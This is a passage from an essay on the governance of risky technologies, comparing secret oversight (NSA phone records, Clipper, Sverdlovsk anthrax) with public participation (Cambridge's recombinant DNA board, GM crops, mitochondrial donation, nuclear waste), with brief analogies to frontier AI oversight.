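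According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the investigators uncovered programmes that the public had never heard of. Two of them, SHAMROCK and MINARET, belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Under SHAMROCK, telegraph companies had given the government copies of most international telegrams for nearly 30 years. Under MINARET, analysts searched messages for the names of Americans, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the war. The FBI ran a programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt groups it considered a threat to the social order. In 1964 FBI officials posted Martin Luther King a recording of his affairs, with a letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* notes that President Ford wanted to release only a summary of the committee's findings, but the committee published 2,702 pages.

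These abuses happened under an earlier system of trusted representatives. A few senior members of Congress had been responsible for overseeing the CIA since 1947, but they seldom asked questions. One of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, said in 1956 that there were things about the agency he would rather not know.

Congress then formalized oversight by creating permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1978 it also set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, where federal judges decide in secret whether the government may spy on people inside the United States. Usually only the government's lawyers appear. By the end of 2012 the court had received about 34,000 applications and rejected 11. That looks like weak scrutiny, although the presiding judge reported in 2013 that over a three-month period the government had substantially changed about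 a quarter of its applications during the court's review.

Public trust in the agencies fell during these years, but the committee caused only part of the fall, since most of it came before the committee existed. Gallup found that 84% of Americans had a highly favourable view of the FBI in the mid-1960s, 52% in 1973 and 37% in 1975.

### Everyone's telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the government ask the secret court for business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the court agreed that this could cover the records of most telephone calls in the country. The government had argued that it needed all of them because nobody could know in advance which calls would matter. Every day, telephone companies then sent the NSA the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said.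 The court renewed the order about every 90 days, and more than a dozen different judges approved renewals.

An analyst would start from a phone number with a suspected link to terrorism and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third step would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers.

The court depended on the NSA to report its own mistakes. In early 2009 the judges learned that the agency had been comparing each day's records with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. The court tightened its rules for several months, but the violation had already gone on for almost three years, since the court's first order.

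Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Members could read a classified description of the programme in a secure room, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not send the rest of the House, which included dozens of new members, the letter offering this access. Members who did read the description could not discuss it with voters.

Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the programme and opposed it. In May 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they found out how the government was interpreting the law, but he could not explain why. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false. The Constitution would have protected him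 from prosecution for saying so in the Senate, but he could have lost his place on the committee. An evaluator who is embedded at an AI company and is not allowed to publish would have much the same problem.

### After Snowden

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published the first story based on documents that Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. A week later 13 senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, for an unclassified report. The board's members had security clearance, but it had barely operated until recently. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), all its seats were empty from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only on 29 May 2013, a week before the story.

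Three of the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the NSA's collection of telephone records was illegal. Nearly all the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them. A later report by the board repeats another objection, that a separate law barred telephone companies from sharing customers' records in response to Section 215 orders.

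The government argued that Congress had approved the court's interpretation by renewing the law. Techdirt (2014) quotes the board's reply that accepting this argument would undermine people's ability to know what the law is and hold their representatives accountable for it. This objection would apply even if every member of Congress had read the classified description, because voters still could not have judged their representatives' votes.

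The board also doubted that the programme was useful. EFF (2014), a digital rights group, quotes the board's finding that the programme had made no concrete difference to any counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Officials had told Congress and the public that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 plots or other terrorist activities. Under questioning in October 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, accepted that the telephone records had been essential in only one or two of them.

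One of the dissenting members, Elisebeth Collins Cook, objected to judging the programme only by whether it had stopped an attack so far, according to Free Government Information. She had a point, because a safeguard can be worth having before it has prevented any harm. But collecting almost everyone's records carries risks of its own, so the programme's supporters needed better evidence than the possibility of future use. The White House disagreed with the board about the law. Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, complained that the board should not have reviewed the legality of a programme that courts had upheld, as Packet Storm reports.

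No poll could measure what people thought of the programme before they had heard of it. The closest is a Gallup poll from May 2006, taken after *USA Today* reported that three telephone companies were giving the NSA their records, which two of the companies denied. It found that 43% of Americans approved of the programme and 51% disapproved. In June 2013, after the government had confirmed the programme, 37% approved and 53% disapproved, so confirmation alone seems to have changed few minds.

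Pew's question mentioned efforts to fight terrorism and found more approval at first. Benton's *Half of Americans heard 'nothing at all' about the president's NSA speech* puts Pew's approval figure at 48% in June 2013. Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014) reports that 50% approved and 44% disapproved in July, but 40% approved and 53% disapproved by January. Between June and January, approval fell by 12 points among Democrats and 8 among Republicans, so the decline was not only partisan. Months of further revelations probably lowered approval more than the first story did. Yet four in ten people still approved, and 56% wanted the government to prosecute Snowden.

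Congress took longer to act. Common Dreams (2015) reported early that year that the government had still not ended the programme, although the board had recommended doing so. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise it, and parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection that November. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those linked to a particular person, account or device. The Act also let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government, and required the government to publish the court's important opinions or summaries of them. The NSA shut down the replacement programme in 2019. It had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

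### The agencies' reply

Intelligence officials said Snowden had done serious harm. Alexander called the damage significant and irreversible. Clapper told senators in January 2014 that it was the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history, and that terrorists were learning from it how to avoid surveillance. These claims are hard to judge because the agencies kept most of the evidence secret, and they could reasonably say that publishing it would make things worse. Snowden had also copied many documents on spying abroad, and a foreign target who learns how an agency listens can switch to another way of communicating.

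The argument for secrecy is weaker for the telephone records. The court's interpretation of Section 215 was a general rule, and the government could have published it without naming anyone it was watching. A terrorist who learned that the NSA had everyone's records might have used the telephone less, but anyone that careful would already have suspected that the government could trace calls.

Clapper came close to accepting this. In February 2014 he told the *Daily Beast* that the government would have avoided the problem if it had been open about the programme just after the 2001 attacks. He may have been right, as many Americans would probably have accepted it then. Congress could have debated a public law allowing bulk collection, and left cleared judges and legislators to check how the NSA used it. Cleared overseers can reasonably approve a particular secret operation on the public's behalf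 if the public knows which kinds of operation they may approve. With Section 215, the overseers had also approved a secret interpretation of the law.

### The Clipper chip

Twenty years before Snowden's disclosures, the US government openly proposed a surveillance system. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the Clipper chip, which the White House announced on 16 April 1993. Manufacturers would build the chip into telephones to scramble calls so eavesdroppers could not understand them. But two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in.

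The NSA designed the Clipper chip in secret and persuaded the telephone company AT&T to use it before the public announcement. The government then asked for comments, and only 2 of the 320 it received were positive. In February 1994 it adopted the chip as an official standard anyway. A month later, a CNN/Time poll found that 80% of Americans opposed it.

The NSA kept the chip's encryption method classified, but the government let a few outside experts examine it. They judged it strong, and they seem to have been right. But Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, experimented and found a flaw in the part that gave police access, which embarrassed the government. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA gave him sample devices and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish his results.

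Each Clipper message began with a block of data that police needed to unlock the message. The receiving chip decrypted a message only if this block passed a check, but the check was just 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A criminal's computer could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The criminal could then use the government's encryption without sending the data police needed. The *New York Times* reported this flaw on its front page in June 1994, less than 14 months after the government announced Clipper, whereas the telephone records programme had run under court orders for seven years before the public could examine it.

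The flaw may not have caused Clipper's failure. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it needed expensive hardware when software could encrypt calls for almost nothing. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the technology industry's warning that such schemes would cost it sales abroad. Clipper was dead by 1996, according to EFF, though officials promoted similar schemes for a few more years.

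Clipper is also an imperfect contrast with Section 215, because the government could not have kept it secret. It needed companies to build the chip and customers to buy it, and both could refuse. People could avoid the telephone records programme only by giving up the telephone. Openness explains how outsiders found Clipper's flaw so quickly, but the public's power to refuse the product probably explains more of why the government gave up.

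### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975 and banned them from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines.

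On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who had died.

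The false account may have led to deaths. In Meselson and colleagues' list of patients, at least 23 of the dead first fell ill on 13 April or later, at least 11 days after the release. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before they have symptoms. If the army had told doctors at once where the wind had carried the spores, the doctors could have given antibiotics to the thousands of people who lived and worked there. The city gave antibiotics to patients' households and began a vaccination campaign in mid-April, but officials also spent time confiscating meat, and police shot stray dogs.

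In 1980, after émigrés reported the accident, the United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. The Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which described the charge as an excuse for an arms race. Foreigners could not visit Sverdlovsk, so nobody could settle the argument. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was sceptical, and in 1988 he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". This was perhaps partly because American officials were also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a claim that investigators, including Meselson, found no good evidence for. Without inspections, it was hard to tell that the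 Sverdlovsk accusation was true and the yellow rain accusation was unfounded.

The Soviet side was suspicious too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, has said that he believed the Americans were hiding a programme until he toured their old sites in December 1991. Nixon had publicly renounced the weapons, but the Soviet Union had no inspectors to confirm that the Americans had given them up. This suspicion probably made it easier for Soviet scientists to keep working on biological weapons, though it doesn't excuse the Soviet programme.

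Officials also deceived people in their own government. Boris Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, later said that the official finding had blamed a dog for spreading the disease. As president of Russia in 1992, he admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson finally got permission to investigate.

His team interviewed victims' families, read names on graves, studied notes from 42 autopsies and mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April. Of these, 57 had been in a strip about 4 kilometres long running south from Compound 19, and three others lived in the strip. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes beside the compound, starting on 2 April. The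 wind blew along the strip on 2 April but hardly ever during the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had come from the compound, as American intelligence had said for years.

They estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. That amount could have come from the defensive research the treaty allowed, so the estimate did not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. American experts thought the compound must have released pounds. Yeltsin's admission and Alibek's account are better evidence of a violation, but a Russian general was still denying the military's responsibility in 1998.

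An inspection in 1980 would probably have ended the dispute about meat, but it might not have uncovered the whole programme. Vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, and Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons work from UN inspectors for four years after the 1991 Gulf War. After the accident, the Soviet Union moved its anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton report that the new plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets and its own biodefence work.

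### Secrets that never came out

The people running each secret programme controlled much of the information others needed to judge it. The secret court relied on the NSA's reports, Congress on officials' briefings and Sverdlovsk's doctors on what the army would admit. But these programmes are a biased sample, because historians can study only those that were exposed.

Suppose a government runs 100 secret programmes and 20 of them are abusive. If half of the abusive ones leak, because insiders object, and 5% of the others leak, the public will hear about 10 abusive programmes and 4 acceptable ones. About 71% of the programmes the public knows about will then be abusive, compared with 20% of all the programmes. If officials instead hide their worst conduct most carefully, abusive programmes could be underrepresented among those the public knows about. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure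 events from 1975-2016* calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since the treaty took effect, but says it is nearly certain that there were several others.

This objection applies less to the Church Committee's evidence, because its investigators searched the agencies' files and did not have to wait for a leak. But they began with agencies already under suspicion, so we can't infer from their findings how common abuse was across the government.

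Some secret programmes win public approval once people learn about them. Nearly 10,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and the public knew almost nothing about it until 1974. Most people in Britain were then proud of it. The codebreakers had spied on a foreign enemy in a war that the public supported, and the war was long over. An AI programme that a government intends to continue and that affects its own citizens is more like the collection of telephone records.

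The missing cases therefore make it impossible to say how often secret oversight fails. But even without them, one clear failure is enough to refute the claim that approval by cleared representatives guarantees legality or public acceptance.

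## Genetic engineering and nuclear waste with the public involved

Officials who hid dangerous programmes often made the eventual conflict worse, but involving the public might not have prevented it. People who take part in a decision may come to accept it, or they may discover how much they dislike it and how many others agree. Both have happened with genetic engineering and nuclear waste. In some cases a few local residents had the power to stop the project, while in others thousands of people gave their views after the government had already made most of the important choices.

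### Biologists who paused their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Within two years a newly discovered enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, so Pollack's objection now applied to other laboratories too.

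In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside a cell. As far as anyone knows, biologists did stop this research, whereas some physicists had refused when Szilard asked them only to stop publishing. Berg's group had an easier task than Szilard, since there was no war and the pause was due to last only until a conference the following February.

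That conference took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final guest list of about 150 molecular biologists, 60 of them from outside the United States. A few lawyers also attended, along with 16 journalists, who had to agree not to file stories until the meeting ended. Nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near laboratories. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent an open letter arguing that such decisions needed public participation. The biologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

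They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned this into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment for laboratories, from P1 to P4, and required scientists to use weakened bacteria for the riskier work. They applied only to NIH-funded research.

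Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, notes that people still hold up Asilomar as a model of scientists governing themselves and winning public trust. What happened over the next few years does not support the claim about public trust. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, recalls half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety", with angry town meetings, bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court. The scientists' openness about the risks may have contributed to this reaction. Bob Neer, who later helped to write local rules for biotechnology companies, told Cambridge Day that residents had taken the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

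### A nun, an engineer and a former mayor

In February 1976 Harvard placed a small newspaper notice about a public meeting on plans to "renovate" laboratory space. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. But some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called a hearing for the same evening that the NIH released its guidelines on recombinant DNA research.

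Vellucci asked why anyone should do the research in one of the most crowded cities in the country, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had asked how to do it safely. Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers to remove causes of sickness, so Cambridge could ban the work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and set up a board to study them.

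The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. In a letter to the council, the City of Cambridge (1976) set out his reasons. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, since the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without fixed views. He therefore picked nine residents:

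- the city's health commissioner
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse
- a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar at Tufts University with links to Science for the People

Sullivan chose the board's members himself instead of drawing lots, and several already had some standing in the city, so the board was not a mini-public. But none of the members did biological research or had anything to gain from a laboratory.

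The board's members met in public twice a week for about four months. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe sessions in which Harvard and MIT researchers explained their plans to non-specialists, and others in which the two sides debated safety rules. The board could hire consultants, demand reports from the universities' safety committees and inspect laboratory designs. It declined to rule on the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. Its report noted that, unlike a panel of scientists, its members had not worried about universities losing grants or researchers. This kept their attention on safety, but led them to give little weight to the harm a ban would have done.

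In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, admired its "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, admired it too, although he thought the board's rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments.

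The council passed the rules 9–0 on 7 February. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work, and added these requirements:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and an outsider whom the city approved.
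- Experiments in P3 laboratories had to use a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives elsewhere.
- Researchers had to test whether their new organisms resisted common antibiotics, and to monitor laboratory workers for escaped bacteria.
- Institutions had to investigate unusual illnesses among workers and report them to the city.
- A new city committee would review every proposal and visit laboratories.
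- Nobody could do experiments that needed more containment than a P3 laboratory with the weakened strain.

A violation in Cambridge could bring a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory, whereas the NIH could only withhold money. The city's committee also gave residents a permanent part in watching the research. Time's *Doomsday* called the standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, which is fair for the safety measures but not for enforcement or public involvement.

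The delay was fairly minor. The Economist's *One city's concern* put it at seven months, but Harvard lost less time than MIT because its new laboratories would not have been ready before May anyway. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the fiercest argument on the night of the vote was about who would pay for the new committee, which would cost at most $24,000 a year.

### Did the board build an industry?

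Cambridge later became one of the world's centres of biotechnology, and about 130 companies now hold permits to do biological research there. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the public debate with helping to create the trust in which the industry grew. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the city's ordinance, then the strictest in the country, helped to anchor the industry there.

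Some direct evidence supports this. In 1981 the city extended its rules to private companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, the vote was 8–1, with only Vellucci against, and Biogen still planned to move in. The city once left the rules out of its published bylaws by mistake, so they did not apply, and Biogen's officials reminded it to put them back. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler explains that investors will bet on a discovery, but a bank lending money for a factory wants to know that the city will still allow it in ten years.

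The neighbouring city of Somerville, by contrast, had no such rules in 1981, when the Genetics Institute, a company founded by two Harvard scientists, wanted to open a laboratory there. The Harvard Crimson's *Somerville Officials Debate DNA Law* describes 200 people crowding into city hall and officials proposing an ordinance stricter than Cambridge's. The company went to Boston instead.

This evidence helps explain why companies chose Cambridge over Somerville, but it explains much less about why they chose the Boston area at all. *Translating Emergent Technologies into Novel Therapeutics* (Umemura, 2025) lists many other causes. The area had two great universities, leading hospitals and wealthy investors. It also had 29 acres of cleared land near MIT that NASA had abandoned in 1970. From 1980, federal law let companies patent genetically modified organisms and made it easier for universities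 to license their discoveries.

The timing also suggests that the ordinance was not the main cause. In 1991, fourteen years after it passed, the Boston area had 13% of America's public biotechnology companies, behind New York with 17% and San Francisco with 14%. Boston pulled ahead later, when large drug companies moved research there. Other cities had also held public debates on recombinant DNA, including Princeton, Ann Arbor, Madison and Bloomington, and none of them became a centre on Boston's scale. In California, some companies looked for places with fewer rules, and the industry flourished there too.

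Even the local effect may have come from the rules rather than from public participation. Biogen wanted predictable regulation, and a competent health department could have supplied it without nine citizens meeting twice a week. The board's supporters can reply that rules that officials wrote alone might not have lasted. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers and answered questions from city officials. Biogen still opened its plant the next year. Residents might have reacted more angrily if they had never had a say, though nobody can know.

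The original conflict did fade. The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) contrasts Cambridge, where people now argue about noise and parking around laboratories, with outlying towns, where they still fear the research. The department helps run the oversight system, so it is not a neutral judge. The danger also turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, with no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA anywhere in the world, so much of the alarm would probably have faded without a board. If one of the laboratories had started an epidemic, people would now cite the same board as an example of experts misleading citizens.

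### Britain debates genetically modified crops

By the late 1990s the British press was calling genetically modified (GM) crops "Frankenstein food", supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their products, and protesters were tearing up trial fields. On the advice of an official commission, the government paid for a national debate, "GM Nation?", which a board independent of ministers organised. It ran for about six weeks in June and July 2003. An estimated 20,000 people attended about 675 meetings, mostly local ones that anyone could hold, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires.

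Of the respondents, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% did not want to eat GM food. But these people, roughly 1 in 1,200 British adults, had chosen to take part, and many already held strong views. A representative survey that summer found that 36% opposed GM food and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. The debate therefore exaggerated public hostility, although the survey showed no enthusiasm for the crops.

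The organisers knew about this problem, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue to meet twice in small groups, with time in between to find out more. These participants became more willing to see possible benefits, for instance for poor countries, but also more worried about the risks. Supporters of GM crops had often assumed that people would worry less once they knew more.

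Many participants doubted that the government would listen, and the timing of the debate gave them reason for doubt. British farmers had not yet planted any commercial GM crops, but Britain had already accepted European rules for approving them, and it could not lawfully ban a crop merely because the public disliked it. The debate also took place without the main evidence. The government's reviews of the science and the economics came out in July, as the debate was ending, and the results of three years of farm trials came out in October, after the organisers had published their report.

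In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize for use as cattle feed, with conditions. Its owner, Bayer, gave up the plan three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain still has no commercial GM crops, but this may not be because of the public debate. Supermarkets had rejected GM ingredients years before, and the farm trials had found that two other GM crops harmed wildlife. The dispute also continued after the debate. In 2012 protesters threatened to destroy a trial of GM wheat, and in 2023 campaigners opposed a law that loosened the rules for gene-edited crops in England.

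Britain had also tried involving the public much earlier. In 1994 the Science Museum ran a conference at which 16 lay people questioned experts on plant biotechnology and gave the technology qualified support. Hardly anyone else heard about the conference, no decision depended on it, and the backlash still came a few years later.

### A staged decision on mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg, before or after fertilisation, so that the child has the donor's healthy mitochondria. Girls born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA on to their own children.

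Britain took years to decide whether to allow mitochondrial donation. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit it later by regulation. The fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, then organised scientific reviews, and an independent ethics council reported in 2012. That year the regulator consulted the public through small workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and an online questionnaire. The government consulted again on draft regulations in 2014. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in July 2025.

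Critics say that officials steered the process. The fertility regulator told ministers that the public broadly supported the technique, although most respondents to its open questionnaire opposed it. It relied more on the survey and the workshops, where people were more favourable. This was reasonable, because anyone could fill in the questionnaire and religious groups had strong reasons to do so. But the organisers of "GM Nation?" had given a questionnaire with self-selected respondents a prominent place in their findings, while the fertility regulator discounted one. An official who runs four kinds of consultation can usually find one that supports the policy. This would be harder if officials announced beforehand how much weight they would give each one.

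The critics have a stronger case about language. In 2014 the government adopted a definition of genetic modification that left out mitochondrial donation. Robert Winston, a fertility doctor who supported the technique, said it obviously was genetic modification. People who object to inherited genetic changes might have answered differently if officials had described the technique that way. The Commons also had only 90 minutes to debate the regulations and could not amend them.

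Even so, there has been little public conflict since the vote. The long consultation may have helped, but the technique was also an easier case than GM crops. It offers an obvious benefit to a few families, each of which can decline it, and clinics need the regulator's permission for every patient. People who disapprove of it don't encounter it in their food or in nearby fields, as they might with GM crops. The children can't consent, but that is true of any kind of conception.

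### Nuclear waste and the right to say no

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts want to bury it deep underground. The benefits of nuclear power are spread over a whole country, but some people have to live above the waste. American officials started badly when the Atomic Energy Commission chose a salt mine in Kansas in the early 1970s, then dropped it after the state's geologists pointed out that old drill holes could let water in.

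In 1982 Congress passed a law that promised a fair comparison of several sites for nuclear waste. By 1986 the government had a shortlist of three, in Texas, Washington state and Nevada. The next year, before officials had finished the comparison, Congress ordered them to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Unlike Nevada, Texas and Washington had powerful leaders in the House of Representatives. Nevadans still call the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill". Congress offered the state up to $20 million a year if it gave up its right to object, but Nevada refused.

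That right was weak in any case, because Congress could override a veto by simple majorities in both houses, and it did so after Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and through Senator Harry Reid, who became the leader of the Senate's Democrats. President Obama's administration stopped funding the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion on it. The waste is still at power stations around the country, and taxpayers have paid the companies that own it more than $10 billion because the government did not collect it on time.

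During those years, officials held dozens of public hearings on Yucca Mountain where Nevadans could speak. But Congress had already chosen the site, so the people who testified could at most affect how the government built the repository.

Sweden began in a similar way. In the 1980s the nuclear companies' waste organisation, SKB, drilled test holes without asking residents, and protesters blocked its crews. In 1992 SKB invited every municipality in the country to volunteer for a study. Storuman and Malå, in the far north, agreed, but voted against going further in referendums in 1995 and 1997 respectively, and SKB left both. It then turned to places that already had nuclear plants, and two of them, Östhammar and Oskarshamn, agreed to detailed investigations. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009. The municipal council had a legal right to decide, and in 2020 it voted 38 to 7 in favour. Construction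 began in January 2025.

Finnish law gives the host municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear waste repository. Eurajoki, which already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept one, and parliament approved the plan 159 to 3 the next year. The builders have since dug the tunnels and installed the equipment for burying the spent fuel.

Money and familiarity with nuclear power are rival explanations. Eurajoki collects large property taxes from its reactors, and many of its residents have worked in them. The Swedish companies promised the two finalists development projects worth up to 2 billion kronor, most of it for the one not chosen. Neither of the northern municipalities that refused had a nuclear industry. Still, Sweden is the best evidence that the power to refuse matters, because the same organisation met much more resistance when it drilled without permission than after it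 began asking.

A veto can also leave a country without a site. In January 2013 two borough councils in Cumbria, in north-west England, voted to continue the search for a repository there, but the county council ended it by voting to withdraw. In Nevada, the Yucca Mountain repository might have gone ahead if the veto had belonged to Nye County, which contains the site and whose officials have been much friendlier to the project than the state has. So it matters a great deal who holds the veto. The nearest residents may want the jobs, while people further away would have waste driven through their area without that benefit.

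### Comparing the cases

| Case | When the public came in | Who could refuse | Effect on the decision | Later conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | After the federal guidelines, before the city decided | The city council | Research went ahead with extra rules | Low, mostly about noise and parking |
| GM crops in Britain | After the main European laws, before commercial planting | No participant or local council | Unclear; one crop approved, then withdrawn | High, and it returned in 2012 and 2023 |
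| Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Several stages before the final vote | Parliament, and each family for itself | Probably helped ministers to proceed | Low |
| Yucca Mountain | After Congress had chosen the site | Nevada, but Congress could override it | Little, until Nevada gained power in the Senate | High for more than 30 years |
| Swedish nuclear waste, from 1992 | Before the choice of site | The municipality, except in rare circumstances | Two places refused and one accepted | Low |
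| Finnish nuclear waste | Before the choice of site | The municipality | The host accepted | Low |

The outcome best matches whether the people who would live with the risk could refuse it. Conflict later stayed low in Cambridge, Sweden and Finland, where they could, and continued in Nevada and in the debate on GM crops, where they could not. The number of participants seems to matter much less, since nine people in Cambridge did more to calm a dispute than 20,000 at the GM meetings.

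Mitochondrial donation is the exception, because conflict stayed low even though no member of the public could block it. Each family's freedom to decline is not a very convincing explanation, because shoppers could often avoid GM food too, and there was still conflict over it.

Early public involvement fits these cases nearly as well as the power to refuse does, and the two are hard to separate because people who can say no have to be asked before the decision is final. The British conference of 1994 came years before the main controversy and had no lasting effect, which suggests that involving the public early is not enough. But only 16 people took part, and an early process with more publicity might have done better.

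Six cases prove very little. A factor unrelated to conflict, with a 50% chance of matching the outcome in each case, would match at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Someone who tried ten such factors, for example timing, trust, money and religion, would have a 69% chance of finding at least one that fitted that well. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because Finland and Sweden are similar countries, these cases are well known partly because they make good stories, and "low conflict" is a matter of judgment.

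The calm may also have led to the veto, since a government can more safely offer one where it expects people to say yes. Both Nordic repositories ended up in towns that already had reactors. Even if the veto did cause the calm, it would be difficult to copy for frontier AI, because a town can keep out a repository but not the effects of a model used elsewhere.

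## Whether lay people can judge technical questions

None of the nine residents who reviewed Harvard's laboratory plans did biological research, yet scientists on both sides of the dispute admired their report. Sceptics can reply that one good report proves little, and that advanced AI may be harder to understand than a laboratory's safety rules. But people often call a whole decision technical when only part of it is.

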